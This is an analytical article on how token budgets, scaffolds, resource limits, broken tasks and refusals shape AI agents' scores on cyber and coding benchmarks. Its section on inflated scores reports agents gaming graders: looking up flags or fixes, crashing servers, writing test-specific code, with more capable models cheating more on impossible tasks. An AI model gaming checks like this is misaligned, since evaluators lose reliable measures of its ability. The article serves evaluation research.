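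On cyber ranges, larger token budgets help an agent get further through a long attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill.

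The 59% appears to be a relative increase. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and AISI later reported an average of 16 with up to 100 million, which is 63% more. Raising the budget tenfold therefore added about 6 steps, compared with about 8 from eighteen months of new models, from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, at a fixed 10 million tokens.

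The original study found no plateau, but some models levelled off in later tests. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Mythos Preview at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it couldn't get any further. On the much harder industrial attack, even the newest models in the original study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

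### Why caps cut off long tasks first

A longer task usually takes more steps, and the agent rereads its history at each one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of security agents, found that this rereading made input tokens outnumber output tokens by about ten to one. If nothing shortens the history, total tokens grow roughly as the square of the number of steps. If the scaffold summarises the history to keep it below a fixed length, total tokens grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

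AISI compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens agents need, using 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it counted the fewest tokens any tested agent had used in a successful attempt, so that wasteful attempts would not distort the result. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, though with a lot of scatter. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

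AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also gives examples: a one-minute task costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions and a week's work runs into billions. These examples don't fit if the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of at most 1, thousands of tokens could become hundreds of thousands but not millions. The examples imply a much larger exponent:

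- from a minute to an hour: log 1,000 / log 60 ≈ 1.7
- from an hour to a 40-hour week: log 1,000 / log 40 ≈ 1.9

Even with 9,000 tokens for the minute and only 1 billion for the week, the exponent is about 1.5. AISI's figure makes more sense as a description of how task length grows with tokens:

task length ∝ tokens^0.7 to tokens^1.0

On this reading, tokens grow as task length to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, and 1.4 is close to the lowest value the examples allow. Two measurements of time horizons also support it. AISI's time horizon rose from 2 to 14 hours with 20 times the tokens, which means it grew as tokens to the power of 0.65. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times the tokens, which gives a power of 0.76. AISI has not published the full analysis, so it is still an inference that the exponent applies to tokens rather than to task length. The difference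 matters for planning an evaluation, because doubling the length of the tasks would take 2 to 2.7 times as many tokens on this reading, but only 1.6 to 2 times as many on the other.

Human time is a much weaker guide to token use on SWE-bench Verified. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with agents' token use and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks would take a person between a few minutes and a few hours, whereas AISI's comparison covers a far wider range. The paper also counted all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones, while AISI counted only those in the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. Human time can therefore indicate roughly how large a token budget a set of tasks needs, but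 not how many tokens a particular bug fix will take.

A token budget that is too low can hide an ability almost completely. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent building circuit simulations passed 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, usually because it spent the whole budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. It also passed all four runs in which the researchers raised the real limit but left the old one in the instructions, so the higher limit itself made the difference.

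### How the budget changes a trend

Token caps cut off long tasks first, so they shorten time horizons most for the models that could otherwise finish the longest tasks. AISI found that one recent model's 80% horizon on security tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

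AISI earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. The 2.9-month figure is only an illustration, because AISI fitted the 4.7-month and 60% results to different sets of models.

The 14-hour horizon is less certain than the 2-hour one. It is an extrapolation, since AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The estimate also depends on a statistical method for handling attempts that hit the cap. The direction of the change is much better supported than its size, because it agrees with the steeper curves that McFadyen and colleagues found for newer models on the same suite.

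METR suggests reporting a single score if the curves of score against token budget flatten at a modest budget. If they keep rising, it suggests a measure that accounts for the budget, such as the slope or the budget needed to reach a given score.

### Forecasting the rest of the curve

Like the curve for training compute, a capability curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measured the shape over longer runs. Five models worked on 134 tasks, such as optimising software and proving theorems, for at least 12 hours each. Averaged over all tasks, the scores followed an S-curve in the logarithm of time:

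S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β is the steepness of the curve. The S-curve's typical error was 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line in log time, though having one more parameter gives the S-curve some advantage. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so AISI's log-linear results are compatible with this result.

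Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point. If this also worked for tokens, evaluators could estimate scores at large budgets from runs at small ones. But these curves were extended to less than twice the fitted time, while AISI's larger token budget is 20 times its smaller one. The method also depends on averaging, because scores on single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps.

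### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens per task can use them all on one attempt or split them between ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's full budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on HLE, where the agent answers a question without tools. It added only 6 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 each on SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. On those three, splitting beat a single attempt only near the full budget, because a tenth of a smaller budget was too little to finish the task.

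The newest models gained less from splitting the token budget into several attempts. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, probably because it is better at using a long run.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which coding agents in sessions of up to 100 million tokens at first improved faster than a series of independent attempts, but fell behind as the sessions grew. Old material in the history can distract an agent or lead it to stop too early. *EdgeBench*, however, found that continuous work beat independent restarts. Its tasks give detailed feedback throughout, which may make a long history more useful.

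### Trading test-time compute for training compute

Suppose a developer has a weaker model and a large budget for running it. How much training compute could the extra tokens replace? In AISI's tests, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon 7 times as long. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured within model families (an exponent of 0.454), the same gain would take about 70 times as much training compute:

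7^(1/0.454) ≈ 73

This exchange rate is very rough, because it combines security tasks at 80% reliability with mostly software tasks at 50%. It also starts from a token budget that AISI deliberately set low. Much of the gain comes from letting models finish work they could already do, and it won't repeat with every further 20-fold increase.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates two reasons an agent may use more tokens. The task may be bigger, so that a person would also need more hours, or the agent may use more tokens per hour of human work. The post's conjecture, illustrated with invented data, is that compute rises in proportion to task length at first. Beyond some length that depends on the model, returns get worse, and doubling the horizon might take eight times the compute. AISI's result falls between proportional growth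 and that steeper rate, with 20 times the tokens for tasks 7 times as long, or about 3 times as many tokens per hour of human work.

Training compute also has a practical advantage, because the developer pays for it once and can spread the cost over every user, while someone has to pay for test-time compute on every task. And if a model has reached its limit, as Sonnet 4.5 apparently had on The Last Ones, more tokens add little to its score.

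Extra tokens helped an open-weight model a great deal on CTFs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. They then replayed the records to see which attempts would have succeeded within $0.80. The agents weren't told about either limit.

| Model | Within $0.80 | Within $2.10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
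| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |

With the larger cap, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored well above Opus 4.8 and came within 8 points of GPT-5.5. It averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with GPT-5.5's 21, which was affordable because DeepSeek's tokens are cheap. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also scored 86.3%.

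However, GPT-5.5 scored higher with $0.80 than DeepSeek v4 Flash did with $2.10. DeepSeek also failed more than twice as often at the full cap and cost more per solved task ($1.45 against $1.16). The comparison doesn't isolate training compute, because the models also differ in data and methods. Claude Fable 5 refused every task, so it would have scored zero at any budget.

The same approach failed on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues also gave agents the logs of a simulated company and asked them to investigate two past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with about a seventh as many tool calls as DeepSeek made under the smaller cap. An agent in a CTF usually finds out when an exploit has failed and can try another, but an agent that has missed the important field in a log can keep searching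 without noticing. These logs have been public for years, though, and Opus 4.8 could earn half the points from the questions alone, without tools.

Open-weight models have also caught up on longer attacks. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026, they can now carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended company network, which only closed models could do before.

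### Whether feedback and large budgets flatter the model

An agent that is told whether each answer is right and can retry up to 999 times has help that many users couldn't provide. METR cites AlphaCode, an older programming system, as an extreme example. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries and to over 30% with a million.

McFadyen and colleagues compared results with and without feedback, which answers part of this objection. Feedback clearly helped on HLE, where repeated answers added 25 points with it and 9 without. It helped slightly on SWE-bench Pro (16 points against 13) and had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. The gains from larger budgets were nearly the same with and without feedback, except on HLE.

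Even in the condition without feedback, the scoring was generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Scores on SWE-bench Pro did not change, because agents that found a correct fix kept it. Larger budgets still raised scores under all three rules, so the choice of rule affected the level of the scores more than the shape of the curves.

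Feedback is usually realistic for hacking, since an attacker can tell whether a password works or a file has opened, whereas the right answer to a medical question may not be clear until much later.

A token budget is unrealistically large only in relation to what the work would otherwise cost. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents must rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code, and can use up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks, so the model cost between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human work. One of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

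Most software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that each problem in WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend a few dollars at most. Compared with the cost of human labour, the usual budgets are small, and even AISI's 50-million-token attempts are cheap.

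MirrorCode's programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may therefore have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results.

Models still differ clearly in score even with budgets this large. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that no model could rebuild the most complex programs. According to figures quoted by Import AI (2026), the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

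## How the scaffold and test environment change the score

A different scaffold can nearly double a model's score without a larger budget. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one scaffold and 78% in another, and the second run cost about half as much. But the same model's time horizon hardly changed when METR moved it from a very simple scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing the scaffold seems to matter most when the original one hinders the model.

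### What a scaffold adds

METR (2026) compares the simple ReAct loop with three other scaffolds. In Triframe, which METR built, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor and much longer instructions. Claude Code can also start subagents, extra copies of the model that search the code or plan the next steps.

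Each part of a scaffold can help or hurt:

| Part | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent doesn't have to build or install what it needs | The model may call an unfamiliar tool incorrectly |
| Memory | Important facts survive when the transcript gets too long | A summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later |
| Planning prompts | The agent thinks before it acts | The agent may stick to a bad plan |
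| Retries | The agent can recover from a bad start | Retries use up tokens, and some tasks limit them |
| Checking | The agent catches wrong answers before submitting them | The agent may run out of budget while checking |

METR saw the planning problem when Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code. The model made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor when it reached the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

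In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and found that agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that fixed an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. These are correlations, and an agent that is close to a solution has more to check, so adding a checking step to every run might help less.

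A scaffold that suits one model can hinder another. Models behave differently, partly because of the software their developers trained them with. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering more help, although no user was present. On CyberGym, the benchmark of past software flaws, OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation, which ended the attempt. It solved 2.5% of the tasks, and a scaffold that told it to continue might have raised that score. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

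### Four agents with the same model

Wang and colleagues compared four agents on CyberGym, all using GPT-4.1 and limited to an average cost of about $2 per task. OpenHands and Codex are general coding agents, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent were designed for CTF tasks. All four had similar success rates but often solved different tasks.

OpenHands solved 141 of the 1,507 tasks, or 9.4%. At least one of the four agents solved 18.4%, or about 277 tasks, so the other three solved about 136 that OpenHands missed. If each agent had solved 9.4%, the combined rate would depend on the overlap like this:

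| Overlap between the four agents | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|
| All solve the same tasks | 9.4% |
| Actual result | 18.4% |
| Successes are independent | 32% |
| No task solved twice | 37% |

On average, therefore, about two of the four agents solved each task that at least one of them solved (4 × 141 / 277 ≈ 2.0). OpenHands tended to chain several shell commands together, while the two CTF agents wrote more Python scripts.

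The combined result doesn't show that a better scaffold could have doubled GPT-4.1's score, because it uses four attempts and about $8 per task, and a single agent would also solve more tasks if it ran four times. In an earlier CTF experiment with GPT-4o, described below, a basic agent solved 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. The CyberGym results lack a comparison with four attempts by OpenHands alone. If OpenHands also solved about 18% of the tasks that way, using different scaffolds would have added nothing beyond the extra attempts.

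### Gains from better scaffolds

An early experiment found that post-training raised GPT-4's score more than better scaffolding did. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks that it had not used to develop its agents. Each task had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off. In the same basic scaffold, the pretrained model solved about 5% of the tasks and the post-trained version of June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

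METR spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the pretrained model, so the experiment may exaggerate the gain from post-training. In the same experiment, two public agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

Scaffolding looked much more powerful on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 security tasks at high-school level. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, report these results:

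| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent with Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 (29%) |
| The benchmark's original agent with GPT-4 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| EnIGMA | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues, of Palisade Research | 81 of 85 (95%) |

The original set-up allowed ten actions per attempt, showed the agent only its last five steps, and cut each output to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues gave their agent 30 turns per attempt, the full history, longer outputs, more preinstalled tools and a ReAct prompt. GPT-4o chose the actions, and the stronger o1-preview wrote a plan partway through. The original design, with GPT-4o and ten attempts per task, solved 43 of the 85 tasks with at most 100 turns on each. The redesign nearly doubled that score with five attempts per task, or at most 150 turns.

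The table makes the progress look larger than it was. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed websites that were no longer available. If all 15 counted as failures, the score would be 81%, only 9 points above EnIGMA's. The models also differ, and OpenAI's may have been trained on some of the tasks. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them on tasks that were probably easy anyway.

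Removing one improvement at a time had little effect. The agent still solved 78 tasks when it lost either the extra tools or planning. Returning to the original way of reading the model's commands lowered the total to 73, and using the smaller GPT-4o mini for the actions lowered it to 71. The researchers credit the ReAct prompt with the largest gain.

METR and Palisade probably got different results because they started from different baselines. METR's basic agent could already run commands and read the output properly. The original InterCode agent often could not see enough of what it had done, and it sometimes found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

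A larger recent gain comes from a company's own figures. According to depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company raised the success rate on CyberGym from about 28% to 53%. The 28% was Anthropic's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while depthfirst mainly used GPT-5, so the comparison mixes a change of model with a change of scaffold. The company's results on 50 development tasks help to separate the two:

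| Set-up | Success rate on the development tasks |
|---|---|
| Baseline agent with Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Baseline agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
| With an explanation of how the test works | 38% |
| With tools for observing the program as it runs | 41% |
| With a separate agent for that work | 48% |
| With subagents for small jobs | 51% |

Changing the model added 8 of the 29 points, and the scaffold added the rest. Each task is worth 2 points here, so some of the smaller steps could be chance. The final 53% is more reliable because it comes from about 1,320 other tasks. However, depthfirst does not report how many tokens the new design used.

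Explaining the test to the agent was a surprisingly easy improvement. Without that explanation, the agent would submit a plausible input that caused no crash, treat the test as broken and stop.

Outsiders with little money can also improve an agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an open 32-billion-parameter model's results on InterCode-CTF could be improved with eight hours on one H100 chip, computing time that cost less than $36. The methods were more attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts, revised scaffolds and further training. The best one raised the success rate from 58% to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, on 36 tasks kept separate from development. Much of this gain came from extra computation during the test, so it can't be credited to the scaffold alone. It also depended on being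 able to start again after a failure, which a real target may not allow.

### Comparisons in which the scaffold mattered little

METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds initially gave each model the same token budget on both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. To see whether the differences could be chance, METR resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, may have been slightly better. Raising the limit for Claude Code to 32 million tokens hardly changed the result.

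One reason may be that Codex and Claude Code are designed for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents have to finish alone. METR also ran Codex with the ordinary GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version meant for that scaffold. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would equal about three months of progress at the pace since 2024.

Kapoor and colleagues found more of an advantage for specialised scaffolds. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks and compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one on some of the benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work.

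In the web browsing tests, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two points. An evaluator who tested both models in the same scaffold would have underestimated one of them.

A model sometimes scores lower in one scaffold only because it needs more time there than the time limit allows. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved OpenAI models from Codex to the plainer Terminus 2, and accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the models had more time for each task.

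### When a new model outgrows its scaffold

The CORE-Bench result came to light because Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, tried the benchmark with Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, compares his scaffold with CORE-Agent, which is specialised for this benchmark:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
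| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 appears to be worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when both run in CORE-Agent, but 36 points better when both run in Claude Code. The scores are consistent with a total of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's lead in CORE-Agent would then be four tasks, which could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain from switching to Claude Code would be 16 tasks, which is too many to dismiss as chance. Higher spending can't explain that gain either, because the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a cost of $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code.

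The leaderboard team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. METR's result supports the second explanation, since Opus 4.5 did as well in plain ReAct as in Claude Code. Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points, even though it came before the 4.5 series. But METR's tasks are different, and both explanations could be partly right.

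Similarly, on CyberGym, Anthropic reported 50% for Opus 4.5 shortly after depthfirst reached 53% with its elaborate system. Depthfirst argues that gains from models and scaffolds add up, but it had not yet tried its system with Opus 4.5. If the new model already does much of the extra agents' work, the combined gain would be smaller than the sum of the two.

Estimating the effect of training compute with a single scaffold is therefore risky. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the log-odds of success fall by 0.4 in CORE-Agent and rise by 1.6 in Claude Code. A regression that corrects for the average difference between scaffolds would still miss most of this discrepancy, because the better scaffold depends on the model.

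### Machines, time limits and broken tasks

An agent can also fail because its computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six set-ups that varied the limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than in the strictest set-up, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

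Tripling the recommended resources cut the share of attempts that failed because of infrastructure from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the resource limit added almost 4 points because agents could then use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that does the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

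SWE-bench was less sensitive, with five times as much memory adding only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the set-ups match. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to about 1.7 times as much training compute, if scores rise with compute at the same rate as for the Qwen3 models on cyber tasks.

Wall-clock time limits also add noise to scores, because they include time spent waiting for the model's replies. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its servers are busier at some hours, though it hasn't measured the effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely reach that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

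Faulty tasks can lower scores more than slow machines can. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed these tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958).

The full paper, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), reports that 57% of the defective tasks had tests that did not match the instructions. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the test failed any solution that altered the database file, although the instructions didn't forbid this. Another 43% broke, at least partly, because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Some time limits were also too tight, so the new version gives the reference solution at least 1.5 times as long as it needs.

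Grading errors can go unnoticed until agents are good enough to trigger them. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20%, and its team did not notice that the grader rejected some valid answers. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code gave many such answers. After the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task, the agent's score rose from 78% to 95%.

Faults in the set-up are common in other benchmarks too. Kapoor and colleagues analysed transcripts from three benchmarks and found that agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Agents can often work around such obstacles, so the obstacles may not have caused every one of these failures.

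### Refusals

Because a refused task counts as a failure, a model that refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share s of the rest has this score:

score = (1 − r) × s

Suppose an older model refuses nothing and solves 60% of the tasks. A newer one refuses 30% and solves 80% of the others, so it scores 56%. The newer model looks slightly worse, although it does much better on the tasks it attempts. Without refusals, it would score somewhere between 56% and 86%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could solve. We can't safely assume it would solve 80% of those too, because models may be more likely to refuse the more advanced attacks, which are also harder.

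Real cases can be more extreme. Claude Fable 5 refused every task in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test. Refusals also affect general benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, which are still a main cause of the remaining errors.

How to count refusals depends on the purpose of the test. A score that includes refusals measures what an ordinary user can get from the public model. To measure what the model could do without its safeguards, an evaluator needs a version with them switched off, as AISI had for its hardest cyber range. Mixing the two kinds of score in one trend would distort the apparent effect of compute, especially if developers put stronger safeguards on their most capable models.

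### What makes scores too high

Agents can also score points without the ability that a benchmark is meant to test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found cases of this in its own test records. It divides them into solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where the agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

On Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, one such case for o3, and none for nine other models. With 40 tasks, three such cases could add at most 7.5 points to a score. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the fix in the project's version history, which was still in the test environment. CAISI also cites a test in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

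Evaluators can look for leaks in the training data by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this on CyberGym. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones, but there were only 142 newer tasks and the difference could be due to chance. The three other models they checked each scored about the same on both sets.

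A scaffold can contain test answers. After paying for runs on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that an official scaffold included real test tasks among its worked examples, and they had to discard the results.

In CAISI's tests, models gamed graders by crashing a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and by writing code that worked only for the specific tests. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that closing two such loopholes in a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities lowered agents' success rates. According to CAISI, researchers who built deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks found that more capable models generally cheated more often. This could make the relation between compute and scores look steeper than it is.

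Choosing the best of many scaffolds also inflates a score, even if no agent cheats. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds once each on 89 tasks. Every scaffold has a 50% chance of solving 45 of the tasks, and the results on the others never vary. A single run then has a standard deviation of:

√(45 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 89 ≈ 3.8 points

The best of ten such runs will be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 5.8 points, above the average by luck alone. Rerunning the winner would remove that luck, but not any advantage from adjusting the scaffold to those tasks. Wei and colleagues and depthfirst avoided this problem by developing their agents on one set of tasks and testing them on another. Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent on the same 85 tasks they reported results for, so their 95% may somewhat overestimate its score on new tasks of the same difficulty.

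### When one scaffold is enough

A score from a single scaffold probably understates a model's ability if many attempts end for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a request for confirmation, a badly formatted command, a missing tool or a crash. Transcripts of the failed attempts usually show this. A scaffold tuned for older, weaker models is also a warning sign, particularly if a new model scores no higher in it than its predecessor did.

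The score is more likely to be a fair estimate if a simple scaffold and the developer's own scaffold give similar results with the same token budget, and if a larger budget adds little. METR's results for Opus 4.5 come closest to this. Agreement isn't proof, since both scaffolds could lack the same tool, but it is stronger evidence when the scaffolds are very different.

A single scaffold can be good enough for ranking models if it lowers all their scores by about the same amount. Evaluators can't assume this for models from different developers or generations. Testing each model in a second scaffold, chosen using separate tasks, would have shown that the order of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench was reversed, for a few hundred dollars.

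## Statistical methods for estimating capability from such scores

Most combinations of model, scaffold and token budget have not been run, so evaluators have to estimate each model's capability from the runs that exist. They can't observe capability directly, and a score also depends on the scaffold, the token budget and the difficulty of the tasks. Kearns (2026) points out that researchers often report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself. Most methods for separating capability from the other factors start from a logistic curve.

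### A curve in ability minus difficulty

The simplest version has one number for each model and one for each task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. These units of log-odds are called logits. The approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different but overlapping exams.

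The scaffold needs a term of its own. Suppose models A and B attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds:

| | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% | 0.61 |
| Model B | 50% | 52% | 0.08 |

If the equation has only one scaffold effect, s, both models have to share it:

log-odds = θ − d + s

The best compromise is 0.34 logits, and the fitted equation then puts B ahead of A by 0.14 logits in both scaffolds. In fact B leads by 10 points in the first scaffold and A leads by 3 in the second. To reproduce that reversal, the equation needs an interaction, u, with a separate value for each pair of model and scaffold:

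log-odds = θ_m − d + s_k + u_mk

The subscripts m and k stand for the model and the scaffold. In this example, the interaction is +0.13 for model A in the second scaffold and model B in the first, and −0.13 for the other two pairs.

Model A has the higher best score, 55% against 52%, but model B has the higher average, 51% against 47.5%. Which model is more capable therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The best score matters more to an evaluator worried about what a determined user could achieve.

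Establishing an interaction takes a lot of data. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the difference between the two scaffold effects (0.53 logits) has a standard error of up to 0.4, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.2.

The last term is for the token budget, B, relative to some reference budget, B₀:

log-odds = θ_m − d + s_k + u_mk + γ_m × log₁₀(B / B₀)

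γ is the gain from a tenfold increase in budget, and it has the subscript m because newer models often gain more. Suppose the second scaffold in the example also had ten times the budget, and this was worth 0.5 logits to both models. Then the scaffold itself added only 0.11 logits for A and took away 0.42 from B.

### When the terms cannot be separated

Developers often test each model only in their own scaffold. Suppose the only published scores are 40% for A in the first scaffold and 52% for B in the second. The gap is 0.49 logits, and the equation (leaving out the interaction and the budget) gives:

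0.49 = (θ_B − θ_A) + (s₂ − s₁)

B could be 0.49 logits more able than A, with two equally good scaffolds. The models could also be equally able, with B's scaffold adding the 0.49, or A could be the better model with a much worse scaffold. All three explanations fit the data perfectly. More tasks would make the 0.49 estimate more precise but would not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

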